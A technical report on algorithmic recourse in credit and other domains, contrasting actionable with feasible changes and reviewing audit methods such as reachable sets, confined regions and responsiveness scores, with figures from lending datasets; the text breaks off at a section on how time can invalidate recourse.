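# The gap between actionable and feasible recourse in credit, criminal justice, healthcare and employment

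## What algorithmic recourse is, and how an allowed change can be out of reach

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to obtain a favourable decision from a model by changing inputs that the model uses. A model here is a program that takes recorded facts about someone, such as income or past arrests, and returns a prediction on which a bank, court, hospital or employer then acts. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defined recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and stated that nobody in machine learning had yet studied it formally. "Fixed" means that the bank, for example, keeps its policy, so any change has to come from the applicant.

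### One refused applicant

Ustun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical credit applicant who has five credit cards, owes $3,250, and has no savings or retirement account. The lender's model rejects her application. Going down to three cards, cutting the debt to $1,000, or opening both accounts would reverse the decision. They call a list of such changes a flipset, and suggest that US lenders include it in the notice they must already send to people they refuse.

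Each entry in the list resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states how a person's inputs would have to differ for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people such explanations after automated decisions. Its example is a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it if they had earned £45,000, with everything else the same. Whether that explanation is true depends only on the model, so it can be true even if the applicant has no prospect of earning £45,000.

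*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two questions that a refused applicant might ask the bank. The first is what profile would have led to the loan, and the second is what actions would have led to that profile. A counterfactual explanation answers only the first, but recourse requires an answer to the second as well.

### The standard problem

Most technical work on recourse solves some version of the problem that Ustun and colleagues wrote down:

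$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of the applicant's inputs and $f$ is the model, which returns $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. The action $a$ is a list of changes with one entry per input. For the applicant who pays down her debt, the debt entry is $-2{,}250$ and every other entry is zero. The action set $A(x)$ contains the changes that an auditor or developer treats as allowed for someone with inputs $x$, written as constraints. The cost is a number that represents the effort a change takes. The problem is to find the lowest-cost allowed action that changes the decision. If no allowed action changes it, the person has a fixed prediction, and for simple enough models a solver can prove this.

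Researchers don't observe effort directly, so they choose a proxy. Ustun and colleagues measure how many percentiles an action moves a person within the whole population on each input. Karimi and colleagues defend this approach with the example of school grades, where moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile is easier than moving from the 90th to the 95th.

Defining the action set takes more judgement. Karimi and colleagues sort inputs into those a person can change directly (a bank balance), those that change only as a result of something else (a credit score, which responds to regular payments), and those that cannot change (a birthplace). Some inputs can change in only one direction; a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Other constraints tie inputs together. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning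 Classifiers*, point out that it is impossible to follow advice to get a master's degree without getting older, even though such advice can pass a check on each input separately.

The expression $x+a$ has the same weakness, because it treats each input as if it changed independently of the others. A raise, for example, usually increases savings as well as salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore replace $x+a$ with the state that a causal model predicts after the action. This is better in principle, but it requires the auditor to know how the inputs affect one another, and the auditor cannot learn that from data on past applicants alone.

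### Four routes after a refusal

Changing herself is only one of the things that the applicant can do, and it is the only one that the standard problem represents.

She can also check whether the lender had her facts right. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists some ordinary errors in lenders' data, such as an out-of-date employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and court records that belong to a stranger with the same name. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires a credit reporting agency to reinvestigate a disputed item free of charge, normally within 30 days of receiving the dispute. In *The law requires companies to delete disputed unverified information from consumer reports*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, repeats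 an older estimate that one American in five has an error on at least one report. That estimate doesn't show how many of the errors are large enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

She can also contest the decision itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestation, which aims to change a past one. Freiesleben and colleagues base the distinction on what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid the loan and tries to become someone who would, while one who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid it. In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest decisions, but only those based solely on automated processing.

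Contesting a decision and planning a new application require different information. To show discrimination, an applicant needs to know whether the model would have approved her had she been of another race, with all else equal, but that does not tell her what to change before she reapplies. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes, since the inputs a lender should not use tend to be ones people cannot change. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a paper on rights to evidence, describes a refused applicant who would need to verify her data, test whether changes alter the outcome, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Contestation in the broad sense covers disputes over data as well as over the decision, because neither requires the person to change.

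The remaining route is to wait. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* bars agencies from reporting certain items past a given age. According to the CFPB, most negative information can stay on a report for seven years and a bankruptcy for up to ten. An applicant refused because of a missed payment six years ago may be a year away from approval without doing anything, but an audit that considers only actions would class her prediction as fixed. Waiting or acting slowly is risky, though, because the standard for approval may change in the meantime. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) gives the example of an applicant who follows the advice from an earlier refusal and is still unsuccessful because others were competing for the same outcome.

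Anyone measuring recourse has to distinguish these routes. If the lender confused an applicant with someone who has the same name, a flipset may well show her an easy way to get approved, and an audit will count her as having recourse, even though she should not have to change anything.

### Actionable and feasible

In the rest of this report, a change is *actionable* if it is in the action set, which depends on the type of input and not on who the person is. A change is *feasible* if a particular person can make it with the means they have and within a stated time.

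Cutting a debt from $3,250 to $1,000 is actionable for almost any borrower. Ignoring interest, an applicant who can spare $200 a month will need a little over eleven months, so the change is feasible for her within a year but not within six months. It isn't feasible for someone who has no money left after monthly expenses.

The action set $A(x)$ doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on $x$, the model's inputs. Two applicants with identical inputs therefore have the same action set and the same lowest-cost action, at the same cost, even if one has rich parents and the other supports a sick parent. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) address this by giving each person $u$ their own set, $\mathcal{F}_u$, within the general set $\mathcal{F}$. They give the example of advising a loan applicant to raise their income by 10%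 and ask for a loan 3% smaller, and they say neither step should be treated as open to everyone. Changes that are possible one at a time may also be impossible together.

Some of the gap comes from a deliberate choice by Ustun and colleagues, who recommend loose limits on inputs such as income so that an auditor does not declare recourse impossible merely because the limits were too tight. They accept that a model can then offer recourse on paper by asking someone to go from $50,000 a year to $1 million, and they expect such cases to stand out in an audit because the calculated cost will be huge. This check works much less well for the $2,250 of debt than for the $1 million income, because the debt change may be a short move in the population ranking and still require more money than a given applicant can find.

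Many papers use "feasible" for what this report calls actionable. Ustun and colleagues call every action in $A(x)$ feasible. Karimi and colleagues treat actionability and feasibility under a single heading, although they add that individual circumstances should shape the set. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for generating recourse that enforces fixed inputs and permitted ranges, and says that this keeps recommendations feasible. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, count a changed profile that wins approval as feasible if it respects the actionability constraints and the known causal ones. They report that their method found recourse for every case they evaluated, but the evaluation did not consider whether anyone had the money or time to make the changes.

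Other papers do distinguish actionable from feasible changes, but they use different terms. Mahajan and colleagues call a change globally feasible if it respects the causal rules that apply to everyone, and locally feasible if it also suits the individual user, who may, for instance, be unable to leave a city for family reasons. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) calls a change "actionable" if it meets the general constraints and "desirable" if it meets the personal ones, which can include what someone is able to afford. If the method in any of these papers cannot give different answers to two people with identical inputs, it measures actionability, whatever term the paper uses.

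### The claim that the gap depends on the domain

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published in May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard survey more than 300 publications on whether explanations of automated decisions serve different groups equally well. They make the claim this report examines, that the gap between actionability and feasibility is "domain-specific". A borrower, they write, gets recourse by handling money differently, while a defendant would have to change their social circumstances. A patient's biology may rule out the change, and a job applicant may need access to institutions that are not equally open to everyone. They infer that a framework that ignores the domain will systematically underestimate the burden on minority groups in the most constrained domains.

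Elsewhere, the survey describes how this could happen. Two groups may need to make changes of the same mathematical size, but poverty, distance or institutional gatekeeping may put the change out of reach for one of them.

The claim is plausible, but Popoola and Sheppard make it in one paragraph and measure none of it. Earlier, they suggest recourse is contestable in criminal justice because racial profiling influences prior arrests, and they cite Ustun and colleagues on credit. Their discussions of healthcare and hiring contain no case of anyone seeking recourse. Their four examples also differ in kind. A biologically impossible change is usually impossible for everyone, so a competent auditor would leave it out of the action set. Access to institutions varies between people, so a list of allowed inputs can't show who lacks it.

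The claim is easier to test in three parts. The first is that, among refused people who have an actionable change, the share who also have a feasible one varies between credit, criminal justice, healthcare and employment. Testing this requires figures from all four domains, with the same definition of feasible and comparable time limits.

Feasibility can also differ between groups within a domain. Among people refused by the same lender, for example, an actionable change may be out of reach more often for one group than for another.

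The last part is that a uniform measure hides both differences. Only some of this follows from the definitions. If every feasible change is also actionable, meaning that the action set leaves out nothing people can really do, then ignoring personal limits can't make recourse look rarer than it is, only more common. The definitions don't imply the part about minority groups. Suppose that a lender refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and that 90 in each have an actionable change. If 70 in each have a feasible change, a measure of actionability overestimates recourse by 20 people in both groups and still compares them correctly. If 80 in one group and 50 in the other have a feasible change, the measure shows the groups as equal even though they differ by 30 people.

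To expose that gap, an auditor would need to know what the people in each group are able to do. Tailoring the measure to the domain would not be enough by itself, because the auditor could draw up an excellent action set for credit alone, apply it to all 200 people, and still find 90 in each group.

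## Testing whether any allowed change would alter the decision

An auditor can check for fixed predictions before learning how much money or time applicants have. If no change in the action set would turn a refusal into an approval, it doesn't matter which of those changes a particular person could make. The auditor needs a written action set and either the model itself or a way to query it.

The first test of this kind came from Ustun and colleagues. They worked with linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total reaches a threshold. They gave the standard problem to an integer-programming solver, a program that searches over combinations of discrete choices, and in their experiments it solved the problem for each refused person in less than a tenth of a second. They also show when an auditor can skip the test. If people can change every input the model uses,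 whatever its current value, and the model does not give everyone the same answer, then everyone has recourse. If even one input is immutable, the auditor has to run the test.

### Writing the action set

Most rules in lending audits are of six types. The table gives one example of each, from the lists in *Prediction without Preclusion* by Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) and *Feature Responsiveness Scores* by Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025). Here $a$ is the change in an input and $x'$ is the input's new value.

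| Type of rule | Example | As a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | The number of dependants stays the same | $a_{\text{dependants}} = 0$ |
| One-directional | "Has applied before" can go from no to yes but not back | $a_{\text{reapplicant}} \ge 0$ |
| Whole-number | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts, and no fractions of one | $x'_{\text{accounts}} \in \{0, 1, \dots, 10\}$ |
| Category encoding | Housing is owned, rented or other, and exactly one of these is true | $x'_{\text{own}} + x'_{\text{rent}} + x'_{\text{other}} = 1$, each term 0 or 1 |
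| Logical implication | Someone without a savings account has a savings balance of zero | $0 \le x'_{\text{balance}} \le M \cdot x'_{\text{account}}$, with $M$ a very large number |
| Causal link | A longer account history means a higher age | $a_{\text{history}} \le a_{\text{age}}$ |

An auditor can check some constraints one input at a time, such as whether an input can change, whether it can only increase or only decrease, and whether it must be a whole number. Encodings, implications and causal links constrain several inputs together, and many programs that suggest recourse cannot enforce these joint constraints.

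If the auditor causally links account history to age but also declares age immutable, account history can't grow, and anyone who needs a longer history to get approved has a fixed prediction. The auditor must instead treat age as an input that nobody can choose to change but that rises as a side effect of other changes. The auditor then has to decide how many years may pass, which in effect sets a time limit for the whole audit.

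All six examples are meant to hold for everyone, and an auditor can find most such rules in a dataset's documentation. Limits specific to one person, like those Budde and colleagues model, come in at a later step.

*Follow the Herd* (2026) proposes learning many of the rules from data. The method trains a generative model on records of how people's inputs changed over time, then uses it to steer recommendations towards similar changes. This could capture regularities that nobody thought to write down. But the records only contain what people did, so they may lack an easy change that few people had any reason to make. The model can also only identify a change as unusual, whereas proving that someone has no recourse requires rules that exclude changes outright.

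### Listing everything a person can reach

Counting the people for whom an ordinary recourse program finds no change is an unreliable way to measure how many lack recourse. Kothari and colleagues trained several models on heloc, a dataset of 5,842 applicants for home-equity credit lines. One model used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They then ran DiCE, a widely used generator of counterfactual explanations, on the applicants whom the XGBoost model refused. DiCE found no change for 42.7% of them, although about half of these people did have recourse. For another 42.1%, it proposed a change that broke at least one rule. Only about 15% of the refused applicants got a suggestion that the rules allowed.

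The comparison is a little unfair to DiCE, which cannot accept rules that link inputs. That limitation is still a good reason not to use such a program for an audit, because an impossible suggestion looks like recourse, while an empty result at least prompts someone to ask why.

Kothari and colleagues' own method lists every set of inputs that a person could end up with. They call this the reachable set:

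$$R_A(x) = \{\,x + a : a \in A(x)\,\}$$

The auditor runs the model on every point in the list. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it approves none, the prediction is fixed when the list is complete, and the method abstains when it is incomplete.

Cheon and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. A lender has repayment records for 160 people. Its two yes-or-no inputs are whether someone is 60 or over and whether they have at least 60,000 in savings.

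| 60 or over | Savings of 60,000 or more | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40 | 10 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 10 | 30 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | 10 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 10 | Refuse |

The most accurate model predicts the majority outcome in each row and classifies 120 of the 160 people correctly. A younger applicant without the savings can either stay as she is or acquire them. The model approves younger applicants with the savings, so she has recourse. An older applicant can only move between the two bottom rows, and the model rejects applicants in both, so saving more would not change the decision.

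There are 70 such older applicants, and 20 of them repaid. They make up 58% of the 120 people refused but 44% of all 160, so a percentage of fixed predictions means little unless the auditor states the denominator.

An accuracy test would not reveal any of this. A model that ignored age and approved everyone with the savings would give all the refused applicants recourse, but it would classify only 100 people correctly instead of 120. A lender who chooses on accuracy alone will therefore choose the model that shuts out everyone over 60.

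Real datasets have dozens of inputs, so the list of results a person can reach through allowed changes gets long. To build it, Kothari and colleagues use a solver to find the smallest allowed change, add the result to the list, exclude that change, and repeat until no allowed change is left. When no rule links two groups of inputs, they make a separate list for each group and then combine the lists. The finished list depends on the rules and not on the model, so an auditor can reuse it for every model a lender is considering.

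Sometimes the auditor can skip the queries. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset repaid their loans, and 50 of them have inputs that a refused applicant could reach. Any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 50 of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 50 people, and the applicant can get approved by matching that person's inputs.

On heloc, Kothari and colleagues found fixed predictions for 22.2% of refused applicants under logistic regression, a standard linear model, and for 31.3% under a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On givemecredit, a dataset of 120,268 borrowers, the order reversed, with 15.6% under logistic regression and 0.2% under the random forest. The type of model is therefore a poor guide to how much recourse it leaves, and so is its accuracy. On heloc, XGBoost and the random forest rank new applicants about equally well, but 22.3% of refused applicants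 have fixed predictions under XGBoost, compared with 31.3% under the random forest.

Even two models of the same type, trained on the same data, can give different audit results. Cheon and colleagues report fixed predictions for 53.1% of the applicants refused by their XGBoost model on heloc. Their figures for logistic regression and the random forest match the earlier ones exactly, so the difference probably comes from how they fitted the XGBoost model rather than from the action set. An audit result applies to one fitted model, so a lender who retrains the model has to run the audit again.

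An auditor can list every reachable point only if each input takes a limited number of values. Kothari and colleagues therefore divide monthly income in givemecredit into bands that start at 3,000, 5,000 and 10,000, so a raise registers only if it moves someone into a higher band. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) instead samples reachable points at random, and its method works with continuous inputs and any model the auditor can query. Cheon and colleagues tested it on german, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers for which they could also compute the complete lists. With thirty sampled points per person, the method detected 88% of the people for whom fewer than one in ten reachable changes would succeed, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

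The auditor gives up certainty by sampling. Under the test's formula, if 299 sampled points all end in refusal, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that less than 1% of a person's allowed changes would succeed. But the person needs only one that works. If 20 of someone's 10,000 allowed combinations of changes would succeed, the test will still usually classify the prediction as fixed.

### Finding whole regions without recourse

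Listing and sampling both start from people whose data the auditor already has, but the next applicant may have a combination of inputs that nobody in the data had. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests entire regions, such as all possible applicants of a given age with two dependants. It calls a region confined if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and responsive if everyone in it has recourse, though many regions are neither.

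To show that a region is confined, the auditor needs a proof that covers every possible person in it and every allowed action. Lawless and colleagues use an infeasibility certificate, which is a recipe for adding up the conditions for recourse so that they contradict each other. The example with age and savings is simple enough to show one. Let $g$ be 1 if an applicant is 60 or over after taking some action, and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if the applicant then has the savings. The most accurate model approves exactly when $s - g \ge 1$. For an older applicant to get approved, three conditions must all hold:

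$$
\begin{aligned}
g - s &\le -1 && \text{(the model approves)}\\
s &\le 1 && \text{(the savings input has a maximum of 1)}\\
-g &\le -1 && \text{(the applicant is still 60 or over)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the three lines cancels everything on the left and leaves $0 \le -1$, which is false, so no action can satisfy all three. The argument does not depend on the applicant's current savings, so it covers every older applicant, including people who have not applied yet.

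In larger problems, the conditions may need different weights before they cancel. Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a set of linear conditions on continuous quantities has no solution. ReVer, a program by Lawless and colleagues, looks for the weights and the region together by searching for the largest "box" (a range of values for each input) for which it can also find a certificate.

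The lemma does not cover whole-number inputs. Finding a certificate for every combination of their values would require more than four trillion certificates for heloc, which has 42 yes-or-no inputs. Lawless and colleagues prove that for most common types of rule, the program can treat whole-number inputs as continuous without changing the answer. For heloc, that left four cases to check.

ReVer was tested on heloc, givemecredit and a set of Twitter accounts, with a logistic regression trained on half of each dataset. Each region held fixed the inputs that people cannot change. Only regions with at least five people in the training half were kept, which left 155 for heloc and 715 for givemecredit. The tests compared ReVer's answers with what an auditor would conclude from checking people one at a time.

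| Result, as a share of regions | heloc | givemecredit |
|---|---|---|
| ReVer proves that everyone has recourse | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| Every observed person has recourse | 91.6% | 72.2% |
| Observed people all have recourse, but someone possible does not | 37.4% | 12.0% |
| The same, and such a person appears in the other half of the data | 1.9% | 3.1% |

An auditor who checked only the observed people in the heloc dataset would have passed 91.6% of the regions and been wrong about 37.4% of all regions. Checking 100 random points in each region did better but still missed fixed predictions in 12.3% of heloc regions.

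The result is less alarming in light of the table's last row, which shows that in most of the regions where the check on observed people was wrong, nobody in the other half of the data had a fixed prediction. Lawless and colleagues reply that a lender will apply its model to far more people than were in its training data, so rare combinations will eventually turn up. That seems right, but they define the space of possible people by the range of each input and some consistency rules, which may allow combinations that no real applicant will ever have. The 37.4% is the share of regions where an assurance that everyone has recourse would have been false, and it doesn't measure how many people are affected.

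Lawless and colleagues also report the share of people with fixed predictions as 22.2% in heloc and 7.4% in givemecredit. They describe these as shares of all data points, but there is reason to doubt this. The heloc figure is exactly the one Kothari and colleagues give as a share of refused applicants. For givemecredit, Kothari and colleagues give 15.6% of refused applicants, and 7.4% is their figure for german. Lawless and colleagues also write that the share varies between 10% and 55% across their datasets, which is inconsistent with 7.4%. They may have copied the wrong number, or their model may differ because they trained it on a different split of the data. Until this is settled, the 7.4% is best left out of comparisons.

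The method's main limit is that it works only for linear models. It could in principle handle others, such as combinations of decision trees, but Lawless and colleagues expect the calculations to become too large. A list of confined regions can also be too long to explain much. Lawless and colleagues found at least 100 regions in each of the three datasets. However, the method needs no personal data, so they could audit a sentencing risk score from its published scoring rules.

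### Measuring the share of changes that succeed

A yes-or-no test does not tell a refused applicant which input to work on. Cheon and colleagues define a responsiveness score for this purpose, with the reasons that lenders give to refused applicants in mind. The score for input $j$ is the share of allowed changes to that input alone, including any side effects, that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\big(f(x+a) = \text{approve} \mid a \in A_j(x)\big)$$

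$A_j(x)$ contains the allowed changes to input $j$, and the formula treats each of them as equally likely.

Their example is a 24-year-old applicant with three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or with none, but not with one. Complex models can produce odd patterns like this. Two of the three possible reductions work, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

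In the earlier example, savings scores 1 and age scores 0 for a younger applicant without savings. For an older applicant, both score 0. Zeros for every input can mean either that the prediction is fixed or that the person has to change two or more inputs together. An auditor who sees only zeros has to run one of the other tests to find out which.

A high score does not show whether the person can make the change, and it depends heavily on the limits in the action set. The applicant in Wachter and colleagues' example earned £30,000 and needed £45,000 to get a loan. Cheon and colleagues mention a billion as a possible loose upper limit for income. With that limit, more than 99.99% of the possible increases would get him the loan, compared with 25% for the same applicant and model when the limit is £50,000.

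Cheon and colleagues say that scores calculated with only the most basic rules are upper bounds on the true ones. This holds for whether changing an input can alter the decision at all, because adding rules never creates a new way to succeed. But the score is the share of allowed changes that succeed, and adding rules can raise that share by removing changes that fail. If the 24-year-old can only afford to pay off one loan, for example, her score for loans rises from 2/3 to 1.

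### How the action set decides the result

All of these tests take the action set as given, so a set that allows unrealistic changes can make nearly everyone appear to have recourse. Kothari and colleagues audited the same logistic regression on the HELOC dataset three times, adding rules each time. With only basic rules, such as immutability and whole numbers, 0.1% of refused applicants had no way to get approved. That figure rose to 14.1% with rules about which direction inputs can change, and to 22.2% with rules that link inputs.

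They conclude that this kind of audit can show that a model is harmful but not that it is safe. If the rules about which changes are allowed hold for everyone, a person whose prediction is fixed under them cannot change the decision. But a person whose prediction could change under those rules may still face limits that the auditor left out.

The condition about the rules matters because an action set can also be too strict. In Ustun and colleagues' example from the german dataset, one applicant's options all include asking for a smaller loan, for instance $3,684 instead of $7,432. Kothari and colleagues' rules for the same dataset freeze the size and length of the loan, along with housing and type of job. They find fixed predictions for 7.4% of the people whom their logistic regression refuses, and some of those people might have been approved for a smaller loan. Whether a smaller loan should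 count as recourse depends on what the money is for. Someone who needs $7,432 for a car may have no use for half of it. But an audit that freezes the loan size tests only whether the person can get a loan of that size, not whether they can get credit at all, and its report should state that.

Mistakes in the rules can block changes just as strict rules can. In the published rules for givemecredit, one entry allows a person's real-estate loans only to increase, and another allows them only to decrease. The mistake may be only in the documentation, but if the software enforced both rules, nobody could change that input.

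There is rarely one correct action set, so *Responsiveness Verification* recommends repeating the test for every version that someone could reasonably defend. One of its examples of a disputed input is the number of dependants, which the table of rules above treats as immutable. Whether that number can change depends on how much time the audit allows. If a person has no recourse under any of the versions, the dispute does not affect the finding. Where people disagree about which rules to include, Kothari and colleagues suggest testing with only the ones that everybody accepts, since a prediction that is fixed under those rules will stay fixed when more are added.

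Ustun and colleagues suggest a quicker way to test limits on how much an input can change. The auditor runs a single audit with very loose limits and records, for each person, the largest percentile shift that the easiest action requires. The auditor can then report how many people would have to move more than 50 percentiles on some input, and how many more than 90, instead of defending one cut-off.

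Varying which changes are allowed can also show why people lack recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained logistic regressions on data from 30,000 credit-card customers, with each model pushed to use fewer inputs than the last. The error rate hardly changed, but fewer people had recourse, and for those who did, the median change they needed almost doubled, from 20 percentiles to 39. The researchers ran the audit with different inputs held fixed and traced the lack of recourse to a single input, which recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records whether the customer has defaulted recently, which can change with time.

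## Checking whether a given person can make the change

An action set can allow an applicant to pay off $2,250 of her debt without showing whether she has the money. To find out, the auditor needs a second set of limits specific to her.

Some people can't change an input that looks easy to change. In *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) discuss two inputs that Ustun and colleagues treat as changeable: the size of a debt and whether someone has a savings account. An American with a huge student loan at a high interest rate may never be able to pay it down, and US law very rarely lets anyone discharge student debt in bankruptcy. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account.

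### What counts as being able

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, base their answer on the capability approach, a theory of well-being first developed by Amartya Sen. The theory distinguishes what people do from their capabilities, meaning what they have a real freedom to do. For example, someone may be able to cycle but always take the bus. A freedom is real only if the person has the means to use it, such as money, credentials or contacts. People also differ in what they can do with the same means because of conversion factors such as disability, discrimination and where they live.

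On this account recourse is a capability, so someone who can't carry out a recommendation doesn't have recourse, even if the action set allows the change. An applicant who could make the change but decides not to does have recourse, so an auditor can't conclude from inaction that the change was infeasible. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also object to measuring cost in population percentiles, because doing so treats everyone as having the same conversion factors.

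Some cases are hard to judge, such as that of a woman who rules out further education because her community would frown on it, though she might have the money and the time. An auditor must either count further education as feasible and ignore a real pressure on her, or count it as infeasible and let her neighbours' disapproval determine what she can do. The capability approach recognises social obstacles but does not specify how strong disapproval must be before it makes someone unable to act.

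### Adding one person's limits to the problem

Budde and colleagues put the personal set $\mathcal{F}_u$ into the standard problem:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}_u(a;x_u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_u^{a})=+1,\quad a\in\mathcal{F}_u\subseteq\mathcal{F},\quad x_u^{a}\in\mathcal{P}$$

Here $x_u^{a}$ is the profile that a causal model predicts for person $u$ after action $a$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the general action set, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the profiles that count as plausible given the data.

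Personal limits can only remove options, so the auditor needn't ask about a person's circumstances if no change allowed by the general rules would alter her prediction. The drawback is that the general rules have to allow a broad range of changes, because nothing an applicant reports about herself can restore an option they wrongly exclude.

A hard constraint removes an input for this person altogether. Soft constraints describe how difficult the remaining changes are, and they enter through the cost:

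$$\mathrm{cost}_u(a;x_u)=\sum_{i} w_{u,i}\,\mathrm{cost}_i(a_i)$$

The sum runs over the inputs that she can change, and $w_{u,i}$ is larger for inputs that she finds harder. People can't be expected to state such weights, so Budde and colleagues let them rank the inputs instead and convert each rank $s$ into a weight:

$$w = w_{\min} + (w_{\max}-w_{\min})\left(\frac{s-1}{s_{\max}-1}\right)^{\alpha}$$

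With four inputs and weights between 1 and 7, setting $\alpha=1$ gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, while $\alpha=2$ gives roughly 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. The applicant's ranking of the inputs is the same in both cases, but the developer's choice of $\alpha$ may change the recommended action.

People are also limited in how far they can change an input. Budde and colleagues imagine someone who could easily raise her income, but by at most 10%, and could raise her savings by 50%, but with great difficulty. They class such limits as soft, although a maximum she can't exceed works like a hard limit. Their experiments vary which inputs people can change and how people rank them, but not how far each input can move, which is what determines whether the applicant with the $2,250 debt can make the change.

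### Changes that bring other changes with them

One action can change several inputs, so Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proposed in *Algorithmic Recourse* to search for the action that requires the least effort, instead of the nearest profile that the model would approve.

Accounting for how one input affects another can change a program's recommendation a good deal. In the equations behind one dataset that Budde and colleagues use, each extra unit of income above a certain level adds 1.5 units of savings. Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding income and savings, and an applicant above that level is 5 units short. A program that treats the inputs as independent recommends 5 units of change in total. A causal program recommends only 2 more units of income, because that increase will add 3 units of savings.

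The reverse case matters more for feasibility. If an applicant can save only out of her pay, and her pay won't rise, her savings won't rise either. An auditor who removes income from the list of things she can change, but leaves savings on it, wrongly assumes that she can save more. Someone with possessions to sell can raise savings directly. According to Budde and colleagues, earlier work on personalised recourse could not distinguish these two people.

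To make the distinction, an auditor has to ask about actions ("could you put more money aside without earning more?") as well as inputs.

### How much recourse personal limits remove

Budde and colleagues used two datasets to test the effect of personal limits. Loan contains artificial applicants generated from equations modelled on German credit data, who can change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Give Me Some Credit contains real borrowers and also has four changeable inputs. The researchers drew the limits and preferences at random instead of collecting them from real people.

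They used two methods, an exhaustive search and a neural network called iCARMA. The search is given the true equations, tries a grid of values for every open input, and rejects implausible results. iCARMA is trained to recommend actions, with a penalty that discourages implausible ones but doesn't rule them out. A result is plausible if the person's new profile is at least as likely, given the data, as the old one. The table shows results for Loan.

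| Inputs a person can change | Search: gets approved | iCARMA: gets approved | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Only iCARMA could run on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, because the true equations are unknown. When the number of open inputs varied randomly from person to person, approvals fell from 88.0% to 75.3% and plausibility fell from 95.6% to 88.6%.

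Most of the drop to 22.0% comes from the plausibility rule. Without that rule, the search found a successful change for 87.6% of people with one open input. The rule rejects unusual profiles, but people can often reach them. For example, an applicant who asks for a much smaller loan and changes nothing else may end up with a rare combination of inputs, even though she only had to enter a different number. The 22.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people with one open input have a feasible change.

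The success rate also depends on which input stays open. When the single open input was always income or loan amount, the search succeeded for 25.9% of people, compared with 16.6% when it was savings or duration. In the Loan equations, income feeds into savings and loan amount feeds into duration, so changing income or loan amount also changes a second input.

The average cost changed little, from 0.057 with four open inputs to 0.078 with two and 0.077 with one. The average covers only people for whom the search found a successful change, so it leaves out people with no way to get approved. An audit that reported only average cost would have missed nearly everything in the table.

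The search succeeded more often with soft constraints, for 95.9% of people, because rankings exclude nothing. When the search ignored the rankings, 61% of people got a recommendation to change the input they had ranked hardest. When it used them, between 39% and 49% did, depending on $\alpha$. If some of these people cannot change that input at all, their recommendations are useless. Budde and colleagues conclude that an audit based only on soft constraints can greatly overestimate recourse.

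The researchers also used Loan for a case study of gender and race. The equations already make gender affect income and other inputs. The researchers assigned race at random, so it didn't affect any input, and let each applicant change only two inputs. They invented two profiles to determine which two. In the "privileged" profile, these were usually income and savings, and in the other, usually loan amount and duration.

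Without any personal limits, women received more demanding and less plausible recommendations than men. Assigning the profiles at random widened that gap, and giving the privileged profile to the top quarter of earners widened it further. In another version, 90% of white applicants and 5% of non-white applicants got the privileged profile. This created a gap between races, although race affected nothing else, and non-white women fared worst.

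The researchers call these profiles stylised and accept that they may not match reality. The racial gap could only come from the profiles, so its size is not evidence about real borrowers. It illustrates the kind of gap that using the same action set for everyone would hide.

### Advice that expires

A person also has to finish the change while it would still alter the decision. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the model stays the same but the applicant's circumstances shift over time.

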